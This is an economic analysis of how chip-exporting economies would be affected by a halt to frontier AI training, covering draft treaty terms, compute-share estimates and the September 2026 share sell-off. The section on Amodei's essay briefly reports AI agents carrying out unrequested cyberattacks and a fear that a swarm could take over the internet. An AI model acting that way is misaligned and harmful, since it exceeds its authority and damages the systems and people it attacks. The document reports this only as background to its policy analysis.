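# Exposure of chip-exporting economies to a halt in frontier AI training

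## What a training halt would stop and what the four economies sell

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the advanced processors, memory chips and chipmaking machines on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs. The finished chips go mainly into data centres that American companies own or rent, so the exports of all four economies now depend on the spending plans of a few firms. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt the development of more capable AI because they think humans could lose control of it. A halt would probably reduce the exporters' orders, by an amount that depends on what governments forbid. Building and using AI models both require chips, and the most detailed proposal would stop companies from building better models but let everyone keep using existing ones.

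### Training, inference and research computing

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the parameters a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model for users, which does not change the parameters. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

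Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells), while a cluster of only a few can run a copy of it. But one copy serves few people, so a popular service needs a great many, and inference fills large data centres too.

Developers do a good deal of computing besides final training runs and inference for users. Before a developer starts the run that produces a named model, it has already run experiments at various scales, generated artificial training data and trained models that it will never release. Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined. The relevant category for an exporter is therefore all research computing, which includes experiments, data generation and training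 but not inference for users. The boundary is slightly blurred, because a model that writes training data for its successor is technically doing inference, but that work has little point if nobody may train the successor.

The same chips can usually handle both training and inference, because both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. But the two strain the hardware differently. Chips that train a model together need fast links because they constantly exchange results, while a chip that answers users spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Google now sells separate training and inference versions of its TPU, the AI chip it designs for itself and its cloud customers. Yet according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, "both chips can run various workloads", and specialisation makes them more efficient. On an earnings call in its 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft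 described its data centres as a "fungible fleet" that covers training, data generation and inference. Microsoft is also using its own Maia 200 chip both to answer users and to generate data for its research team.

Owners could move their research chips to inference after a halt, so the chips would still be of some use to them. But this would also reduce exporters' sales, because each chip moved is one that the owner doesn't need to order new.

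### A narrow halt and a broad one

A narrow halt bans training runs above a set amount of computing but allows experiments and inference. A broad halt ends nearly all research computing at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, but still allows inference. A developer could keep most of its research chips busy under a narrow halt, but under a broad one it would have to find other work for them or stop renting them.

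Governments might well start with the narrow version, a cap on training compute, since a number is easy to write into law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a cap would not pause development, even if governments set it below the amounts developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The speed of that improvement is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that needs ten times the legal limit today would fit under the limit in about two years. At the fast end, it would take roughly seven months. A government that wants to stop progress therefore has to restrict research as well, which is close to a broad halt.

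### The terms of the most detailed draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest text of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft has fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and the halt would last until development could proceed safely, possibly for decades. No government has adopted the draft, and the political will for it does not exist, as Scher and colleagues admit. It is still the best guide to what a halt would mean for chip sales, because it deals with chips clause by clause.

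Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site and may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) still described the 10²⁴ and 10²² lines as central to the proposal nine months later. The ceiling is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) would reach the ceiling in under three hours. Few buyers would order a cluster of that size for the training that remained legal, unless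 they held one of the exemptions the draft allows for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, whatever the size of the experiment. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, may continue. The draft would therefore impose the broad halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which starts from the draft, likewise says that a developer would have to give up frontier research but could keep serving existing models.

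The same article also covers research in the exporters' own laboratories, which neither kind of halt requires. The list of restricted research includes advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips and in designing faster or more efficient ones. A technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to monitor. This would be difficult because a chipmaker that improves its newest process for phone processors also improves it for AI chips. Customers replace working chips largely because the next generation does more for the same money and electricity, so halting improvements could reduce sales even where inference was growing.

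Under Article V, any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, including chips already installed, must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why Scher and colleagues chose that threshold. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for any permitted purpose.

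Article VI covers new AI chips. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and memory and follow each chip through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between members would be presumed approved and sales to non-members presumed denied, a form of export control (a rule that requires a licence to sell certain goods abroad). Each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The reasoning for this stricter rule is that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many, and a state might join the coalition, build up an industry and then leave.

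Production would otherwise continue. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the supply chain, which would make cheating much slower because a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. They decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they doubt that the extra warning time is worth losing the large benefits of running existing models. Permission to make and own AI chips also serves as a reward for joining the agreement.

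The exporters would still be exposed, because Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap the world's annual output of AI chips at a level that allows for replacing old ones and for "modest expansion". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so modest expansion would be a steep cut from that pace. Other designs rely on production limits from the outset. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists quotas on chip output among the main tools of its "pause button". Scher and colleagues see a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring proved unworkable.

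The permission for inference is conditional too. Article VII requires owners to switch off AI hardware whenever inspectors cannot verify how it is being used. The permission also rests on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement becomes weaker the longer AI advances before a halt begins, and Scher and colleagues warn that checking inference might then become impossible. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power down their AI chips and let rivals verify the shutdown, and notes that this would eliminate the economic benefits of inference. It would presumably eliminate demand for new chips as well.

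### One chip from wafer to data centre

Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it would be among the first cloud companies to install Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. The system's GPU passes through all four economies.

Nvidia designs the chip in California but owns no chip factory, so it relies on TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, quite possibly from Shin-Etsu or Sumco, the two big Japanese wafer makers. A machine from Tokyo Electron coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, another Japanese speciality. For the finest patterns, a machine from the Dutch company ASML then prints the circuit onto the film with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other Japanese and American machines etch the pattern into the wafer and add new material, and the cycle repeats for months until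 billions of transistors are in place.

The processor would sit idle much of the time without fast enough memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they make by stacking thin memory chips and wiring them together vertically. They also buy Dutch and Japanese machines for their factories. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit with a packaging method it calls CoWoS. Testing machines, many of them from Japan's Advantest, identify defective units, and assemblers, most of them Taiwanese, build the rest into servers.

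| Economy | Contribution | Main companies | Rivals elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Fabrication on the newest processes, CoWoS packaging, servers | TSMC | Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States), both well behind in AI chips; SMIC in China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron (United States); Chinese makers further back |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | ASML | None in EUV; Nikon and Canon (Japan) in older types |
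| Japan | Wafers, light-sensitive films, machines for coating, etching and testing | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Tokyo Electron, Advantest | Applied Materials, Lam Research and Teradyne (United States) in machines; Siltronic (Germany) and GlobalWafers (Taiwan) in wafers |

According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and they think only two or three of its plants run the process behind most of them. They add that China has begun to build its own supply chain. Competition among the American designers changes little for the four economies, because nearly all of their chips are made in TSMC's factories and use high-bandwidth memory. This includes the AMD chips that Microsoft also buys, Microsoft's own Maia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A supplier with no rivals would still be exposed to a halt, because its customers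 could stop buying even if they couldn't go elsewhere.

Cloud companies often buy the chips that AI developers use for training. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Epoch AI notes, and those companies also use AI chips to serve other customers and for jobs such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. An order to stop training would affect AI developers first, then their rental contracts, then the cloud companies' chip orders, and only after that TSMC's and SK Hynix's purchases of machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron would therefore be the last to be affected.

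The draft, however, could also limit the machine makers' sales even if demand held up. None of the four economies has a seat on the initial Executive Council. Taiwan could not easily sign the agreement, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Even if the coalition then treated Taiwan as a member, the equipment clause would let Beijing veto any new lithography machine that TSMC wanted for making AI chips.

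## How much chip demand a training halt would remove

Chipmakers don't publish how much of their output goes into research on new AI models, and few developers say how they divide their computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, has come closest to measuring this share. It estimates from 2026 figures that research at five leading frontier developers uses roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing, so a broad halt would free about a fifth of the chips for other work. Orders for new chips would probably fall by more than a fifth, and how much more depends mainly on whether inference keeps growing once models stop improving.

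### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five developers used at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
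| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The OpenAI figure is among the better supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave nearly the same answer. The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. Google and Meta are even harder to estimate, because only part of their computing goes to their AI labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate that DeepMind gets around half of Google's AI computing involves "significant guesswork".

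The world total is uncertain too. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but a chip takes weeks or months to install. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were running if the delay averages one quarter, and about 12 million if it averages two. The five developers' share is 38 per cent of the 16 million, 51 per cent of the 12 million, and 31 per cent of all chips sold. Smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics probably account for most of the rest.

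### How much of that computing is research

OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and half on inference. The research half corresponds to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. If the other four developers split their computing the same way, research at all five used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 19 per cent of the 16 million then running. The share falls to 15 per cent if the total includes every chip sold, and rises to 26 per cent if only 12 million were running.

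Assuming an even split between research and inference probably slightly understates research's share of computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research is weak evidence that DeepMind used about a million H100-equivalents for research, or nearly two-thirds of its total. With these estimates for Anthropic and DeepMind, and an even split for Meta and SpaceXAI, the share of world computing that a broad halt would free rises from 19 to 21 per cent.

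Smaller developers spend a much larger share of their computing budgets on research because they have fewer customers to serve. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year. A halt that applied to every developer of general-purpose models would stop this research as well. Nobody has a good figure for the total, but if such research used a tenth of the computing outside the five leading developers, stopping it would add another six percentage points to the reduction.

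There are no firm data on the split in 2026, although Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give some indication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half, against revenue of $16.286 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which the research firm Sacra puts at 1.72 times compute and infrastructure expense. In 2025, compute expense exceeded revenue.

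The ratio is not enough to determine whether paying customers now occupy most of Anthropic's chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost just over $10 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill. The cost of inference per dollar of revenue must therefore have fallen a lot, and the split depends on how far. At 30 cents, inference would be about half the bill, and at 15 cents about a quarter. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a calculation on the forum LessWrong, estimates 11 to 17 cents for two of Anthropic's models. That would leave research well above half the bill, but the estimate relies on guesses about the models' size.

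The split could move in either direction. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) expects Anthropic to sell a growing share of its computing to customers. But developers' own staff are heavy users of finished models too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, has recently been doubling roughly every month. This use counts as inference, but a broad halt would end most of it because its purpose is to build the next model.

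The leading developers' share of all AI computing is also rising. In May, Epoch AI thought it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic would quadruple their computing in 2026. If they did so while the world's total and the other three developers' computing both tripled, the five would hold 44 per cent of the total by the end of the year, up from 38, and half of that is 22 per cent. Nineteen per cent is a reasonable central figure for a broad halt, though the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower.

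A halt limited to final training runs would free much less computing. Denain and Wu found that these runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Research uses 19 per cent of world computing, so at these shares final runs would use between 2 and 4 per cent of the world total. The top of that range is uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training compute. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent.

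Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than computation. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computation is probably higher. For an exporter, though, spending is the better measure, since somebody has to buy a chip even if it sits idle between experiments. A bigger problem is that a low cap would stop not only final runs but also large experiments and big models that developers never meant to release, which would push the figure above 4 per cent. Under a narrow halt, however, developers could use the freed chips for experiments, and their demand might hardly change.

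### Why orders fall by more than use

Chip companies earn their money by selling new chips, and existing chips keep working after a halt. If the world has 100 AI chips and plans to have 300 a year later, it will buy 200. A broad halt frees 19 of the 100. The work done by the other 81 is still set to triple, so it will need 243 chips at the end of the year. Owners already have 100, so they buy 143 instead of 200. The halt therefore cuts chip use by 19 per cent and purchases by 28.5 per cent.

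The general rule is short. Let s be the share of use that the halt ends, and let G be the factor by which the stock was going to grow in a year. Without a halt, owners buy G − 1 chips for each chip they have. With one, they buy G(1 − s) − 1. The difference is G × s, so first-year purchases fall by

s × G / (G − 1).

From the second year on, purchases are lower only by the fraction s, because owners have already put all the freed chips to work. In the example, the stock would have grown from 300 to 900 without the halt, but now grows from 243 to 729. Purchases are therefore 486 instead of 600, or 19 per cent lower.

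The first-year fall is larger when the stock is growing slowly. If the world had planned to go from 100 chips to only 150, the remaining work would need 121.5. Owners would buy 21.5 chips instead of 50, a fall of 57 per cent. The 19 freed chips are the same in both cases, but they replace a larger part of a smaller order. (Makers of chipmaking equipment face a second round of this effect, because chip factories buy most of their machines to expand.)

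The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth over the year to late 2026 at 2.6-fold, which would make the first-year fall 31 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is weak and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

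Cost will probably slow the AI building boom eventually. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of American GDP, and in its May article Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep climbing at this pace without dramatic economic change. A halt after the boom had cooled would therefore cut that year's chip orders by a larger fraction than a halt today.

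These estimates assume that the remaining work grows as fast as it would have without a halt. If it only doubles, the 81 chips' worth of work needs 162 chips at the end of the year, and owners buy 62 instead of 200, a fall of 69 per cent. With the same growth, a narrow halt that frees 3 chips leaves 97 chips' worth of work, which needs 194 chips by the end of the year. Owners then buy 94, a fall of 53 per cent. The table gives the results for other growth rates.

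| Growth in remaining use during the first year | Fall in chip purchases, narrow halt (3% of use ends) | Fall in chip purchases, broad halt (19% of use ends) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold, as planned | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| 2.5-fold | 29% | 49% |
| Twofold | 53% | 69% |
| 1.5-fold | 77% | 89% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If a halt is narrow and remaining use doubles, slower growth accounts for 50 percentage points of the 53-point shortfall in chip purchases, and the stopped training runs account for only 3. An exporter's exposure therefore depends less on how much computing goes into training than on how a halt would affect the growth of all other uses. Slower growth also compounds. If use keeps doubling instead of tripling, second-year purchases are 73 per cent below plan under a broad halt and 68 per cent below under a narrow one.

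These falls are measured against plans for rapid growth. The largest American cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If AI chip spending was going to grow at the same rate, a 28.5 per cent shortfall would still leave it about a fifth higher than the year before. A 69 per cent shortfall would cut it to just over half the previous year's level. The exporters could probably absorb the smaller shortfall without much trouble, but the larger one would be a severe slump for companies that had built factories to meet the planned demand.

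### What the arithmetic leaves out

Owners replace chips that wear out or cost too much to run. If they retire a fifth of the stock each year, normal purchases are larger, and the chips freed by a halt make up a smaller share of them. A broad halt then cuts first-year purchases by 26 per cent instead of 28.5 when the stock is tripling, and by 41 per cent instead of 57 when it is growing 1.5-fold.

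The formula also treats all computing as interchangeable. H100-equivalents measure how many simple operations a chip can perform each second, but TSMC sells wafers and SK Hynix sells memory, and AI chips vary in how much of each they need per operation. Research chips are also not always ideal for serving users, especially now that some chips are designed only for inference. If a freed chip does half the work of a new one, it takes two freed chips to replace one new order.

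Owners with spare chips would also cut their rental prices to attract users, and some uses that are too expensive today would become worthwhile. Lower prices would keep more chips in use but make new chips a worse investment.

AI developers' compute contracts would delay the fall in chip demand only to the extent that cloud companies have made similar commitments to their own suppliers. Almazora reported a $518 billion compute bill for Anthropic at the end of September (*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). Mowshowitz, reading the full filing a month later, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes this money mainly to cloud companies, which could collect it for years while ordering fewer chips.

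The example's most important omission is unfilled demand, since it assumes that everyone who wants computing at the going price already has it. If customers were waiting for another 19 chips' worth, they would take all the freed chips, and owners would still want every chip they had ordered. For that to happen, unfilled demand would have to equal almost a quarter of the use that survived the halt.

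### Whether inference would keep growing

In 2026 customers wanted more AI computing than they could get. By April the big cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI during the year, and according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) even that did not buy enough computing to meet demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that developers were complaining about usage limits, and that TSMC's customers were still asking for more after it announced it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity. Rental prices for GPUs, which normally fall as chips age, rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. In the third quarter Anthropic's profit margin shrank, mostly because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices.

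Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be rising much faster than the industry's ability to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold.

For orders to stay on plan under a broad halt, the remaining 81 chips' worth of work would have to grow 3.7-fold, to 300. Demand for chips grows more slowly than demand for tokens because each chip serves more tokens as hardware improves. Over the year to November, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much of this work. At that rate, tenfold growth in demand for tokens would require between five and six times as many chips. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that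 inference could absorb all the research chips and chip orders would not fall.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Epoch AI itself says that supply and demand are hard to compare directly. The estimate also covers a period when models were improving fast, and some of the demand came from that improvement. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as customers adopted models that could finish long programming tasks. This doesn't show how much customers would have bought if the models had not improved after December.

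The technology analyst Benedict Evans regards the shortage as temporary in *Ways to think about token pricing*. He attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to AI's sudden success in essentially one use, software development, while a trillion dollars or more of new data centres was still on the way. If he is right, inference growth depends on AI proving equally useful in other kinds of work. A halt would make that harder in work that today's models don't do well enough.

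Existing models may already be good enough in many workplaces for adoption to keep growing after a halt. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and most of the economy has had much less time with AI agents than programmers have. A law firm or hospital that is still testing a model from 2026 could keep expanding its use long after a halt. A halt would even make some adoption easier, because companies could build products without worrying that a new release would make them obsolete in six months. Epoch AI argued in an October article that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though it asked in the title whether there is work for them. Adoption would have to reach roughly that scale to use the capacity now being built, with or without a halt.

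Falling prices have helped AI use grow so far. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites July data from the software company Vercel, which showed tokens rising 59 per cent and spending rising 37 per cent as the price per token fell. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. Part of that fall presumably comes from new models that do the same work with less computing, and a broad halt would end that part. This could raise or lower chip sales, because each task would need more chips than it would have without a halt, but fewer tasks would be cheap enough to automate.

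Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent over the three months of its third quarter, a marked slowdown that Mowshowitz attributes partly to rivals having better models. This is some evidence of what happens to a developer whose models fall behind, but weak evidence about a halt. Customers who left Anthropic could go to OpenAI, where their usage still required chips. Under a worldwide halt, no rival would have a better model to offer, so customers' only alternative would be to use AI less.

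Finance is the more serious threat to growth. In June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or run down savings, so the build-out depends on outside investors' confidence. Many of those investors are paying for future models as well as present ones. Barnett cites data centres as an example of investment that assumes continued progress, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, which a broad halt would forbid. A cloud company might cancel a data centre because its lenders doubted the returns, even if users wanted more inference.

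A halt would also relieve developers of their largest optional cost. If half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter went on research, a broad halt would have saved it almost $5 billion in three months. Developers could use some of the savings to cut prices, which would bring in more users. Competition might force them to do so anyway, because developers whose models no longer improve have little to compete on except price. Evans already expects AI models to become a low-margin commodity. That would increase usage but reduce the profits that are supposed to pay for new chips.

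Inference would most likely keep growing after a halt, because demand already exists and adoption is far from complete. It would probably grow more slowly than threefold a year, because investors would be more cautious and fewer new uses would appear. Chips freed from research would also cover some of the growth. A doubling in the first year is a guess, but it is more plausible than no growth or growth on the original plan. If inference doubled, chip orders would fall by more than half under either kind of halt, unless the queue was long enough to make up the difference.

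### If governments restrict inference too

The calculation so far assumes that governments leave inference alone. Barnett's plan does not restrict it because the plan treats existing models as not "catastrophically dangerous", a category that covers models able to speed up AI research substantially and models that could cause mass harm directly. If a developer trained such a model before the halt, inspectors would have to monitor inference, either by looking for forbidden uses or by checking that chips ran only approved models. Small clusters would face the same rules if they could run the dangerous model. These rules might be hard to lift, because nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

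Chip demand could continue under monitoring, since most users have no interest in designing weapons or AI models, and an approved list could include nearly everything that businesses run today. Barnett also wants new chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location. If governments trusted only these chips, owners might have to replace older ones early, which would bring exporters some orders. But monitored computing would cost more, and customers might hesitate to depend on a service that inspectors could suspend.

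The production cap in Scher and colleagues' draft would reduce sales more directly. If "modest expansion" meant growth of 20 per cent a year, the example world would add 20 chips instead of 200, regardless of demand. Sales for expansion would fall by 90 per cent, and most remaining sales would be replacements.

Powering the chips down, Barnett's last resort, would end chip orders altogether, and even a partial shutdown would stop them for a while. If a broad halt had already freed 19 of every 100 chips and governments then shut down half of the remaining use, about 40 chips would still be working and 60 would be idle. If governments then allowed use to double every year, owners could meet the growth from idle chips for almost sixteen months before buying more.

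## The share sell-off of September 2026

No government has halted AI training, so nobody has observed how chip orders respond to a halt. The closest event came in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress and investors sold shares in chip suppliers around the world. The sell-off gives some idea of which suppliers investors consider most exposed, but it is a poor guide to how much a halt would reduce trade.

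### What Amodei proposed

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

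The plan was much milder than either a narrow or a broad halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the second and third steps could reduce chip use, and both need governments to act. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, described the measures Anthropic was taking alone as modest.

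OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported Amodei the same weekend. President Trump did not, saying nobody would stop the AI industry during his presidency. Nvidia's chief executive also argued against slowing down, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the advice "Run as fast as you can." Because Trump was opposed, investors had little reason to expect a compulsory halt soon.

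The idea of a slowdown was not entirely new to investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and that Altman had discussed the need for one with the White House. Share prices respond mainly to surprises, so they may already have reflected some of the effect before September.

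### The falls on 14 September

Chip and AI hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion in market value when trading resumed on Monday 14 September, according to a preliminary estimate reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai by 樊 (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies with American listings, fell 5.86 per cent, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*.

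| Type of supplier | Company | Fall on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASM International (Netherlands) | 10% |
| | BE Semiconductor (Netherlands) | 8.2% |
| | ASML (Netherlands) | 6% |
| Memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 6.4% |
| | Kioxia (Japan) | 6.4% |
| | Micron (United States) | 5.3% |
| | Samsung (South Korea) | 4.1% |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 3.4% |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | 1.2% |

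Shares in the equipment makers fell most, those in the memory makers somewhat less, and those in Nvidia and TSMC least. This fits the expected effect of a halt, which would reduce machine sales by more than chip sales. Machine makers would be the last to lose orders, but a share price reflects many years of expected profits, so a delay of a year or two would do little to protect shareholders. The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix also plan a new group of factories costing over $500 billion, and a strategist at the investment bank Saxo warned that memory could go into surplus if new plants opened faster than demand grew.

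The order of the falls is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because trading in Taipei and Seoul ended before Amsterdam opened. Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven omlaag op beurs na oproep om AI-opmars te vertragen* (2026) reported losses of up to about 5 per cent for the three Dutch companies shortly after the opening. ASM International's loss had roughly doubled by the close. TSMC fell 1.2 per cent in Taipei, but 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reported that its American shares were down 3 per cent before New York opened. Some companies with little direct connection to training also fell heavily. Kioxia makes flash memory, which stores data, rather than high-bandwidth memory, yet it fell as far as SK Hynix. Germany's Infineon, which sells mainly power and car chips, lost more than 6 per cent.

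The size of the falls is even harder to interpret than their order, because a share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much damage they think it would do. If a broad halt would halve the value of chip companies, a 6 per cent fall would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the probability of a halt by about 12 percentage points. The same fall would fit a near-certain slowdown that cost these companies 6 per cent of their future profits.

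### What else happened that day

Several other things hurt share prices on 14 September. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5 per cent, its highest level since October 2023. Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline, and Brent crude oil rose to $105.68 a barrel. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that traders saw an 88 per cent chance of an American interest rate rise that Wednesday.

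These pressures applied to nearly every company, so they probably explain little of the gap between chip shares and the rest of the market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 0.5 per cent, and Choe (2026) noted in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that more of its members rose than fell. Chip suppliers may be unusually sensitive to interest rates, though, because their customers increasingly borrow to build data centres.

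The effect of OpenAI's delayed share listing is harder to separate from that of the call to slow down. In an interview published on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. A listing would have raised money that OpenAI could have spent on computing, so the delay gave investors a reason to sell chip shares even if they expected training to continue at full speed. The delay probably also explains part of the 10.7 per cent fall in the shares of SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a large stake in OpenAI.

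Amodei had also called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Such controls would reduce chip suppliers' sales whether or not training halted, and investors may have taken this into account too.

### Lower spending or noise

Some analysts thought investors were preparing for lower capital spending. The chief market analyst at Interactive Brokers, an American brokerage, said that AI capital spending had driven the earlier rise in share prices, so a slowdown in it would have far-reaching effects on the economy and the stock market. Saxo's strategist said investors had priced AI shares on the assumption that models would keep improving quickly and demand would stay strong. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), citing the American broadcaster CNBC, added that investors feared slower development would limit the adoption of AI. Slower adoption is also the larger threat to exporters'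 orders.

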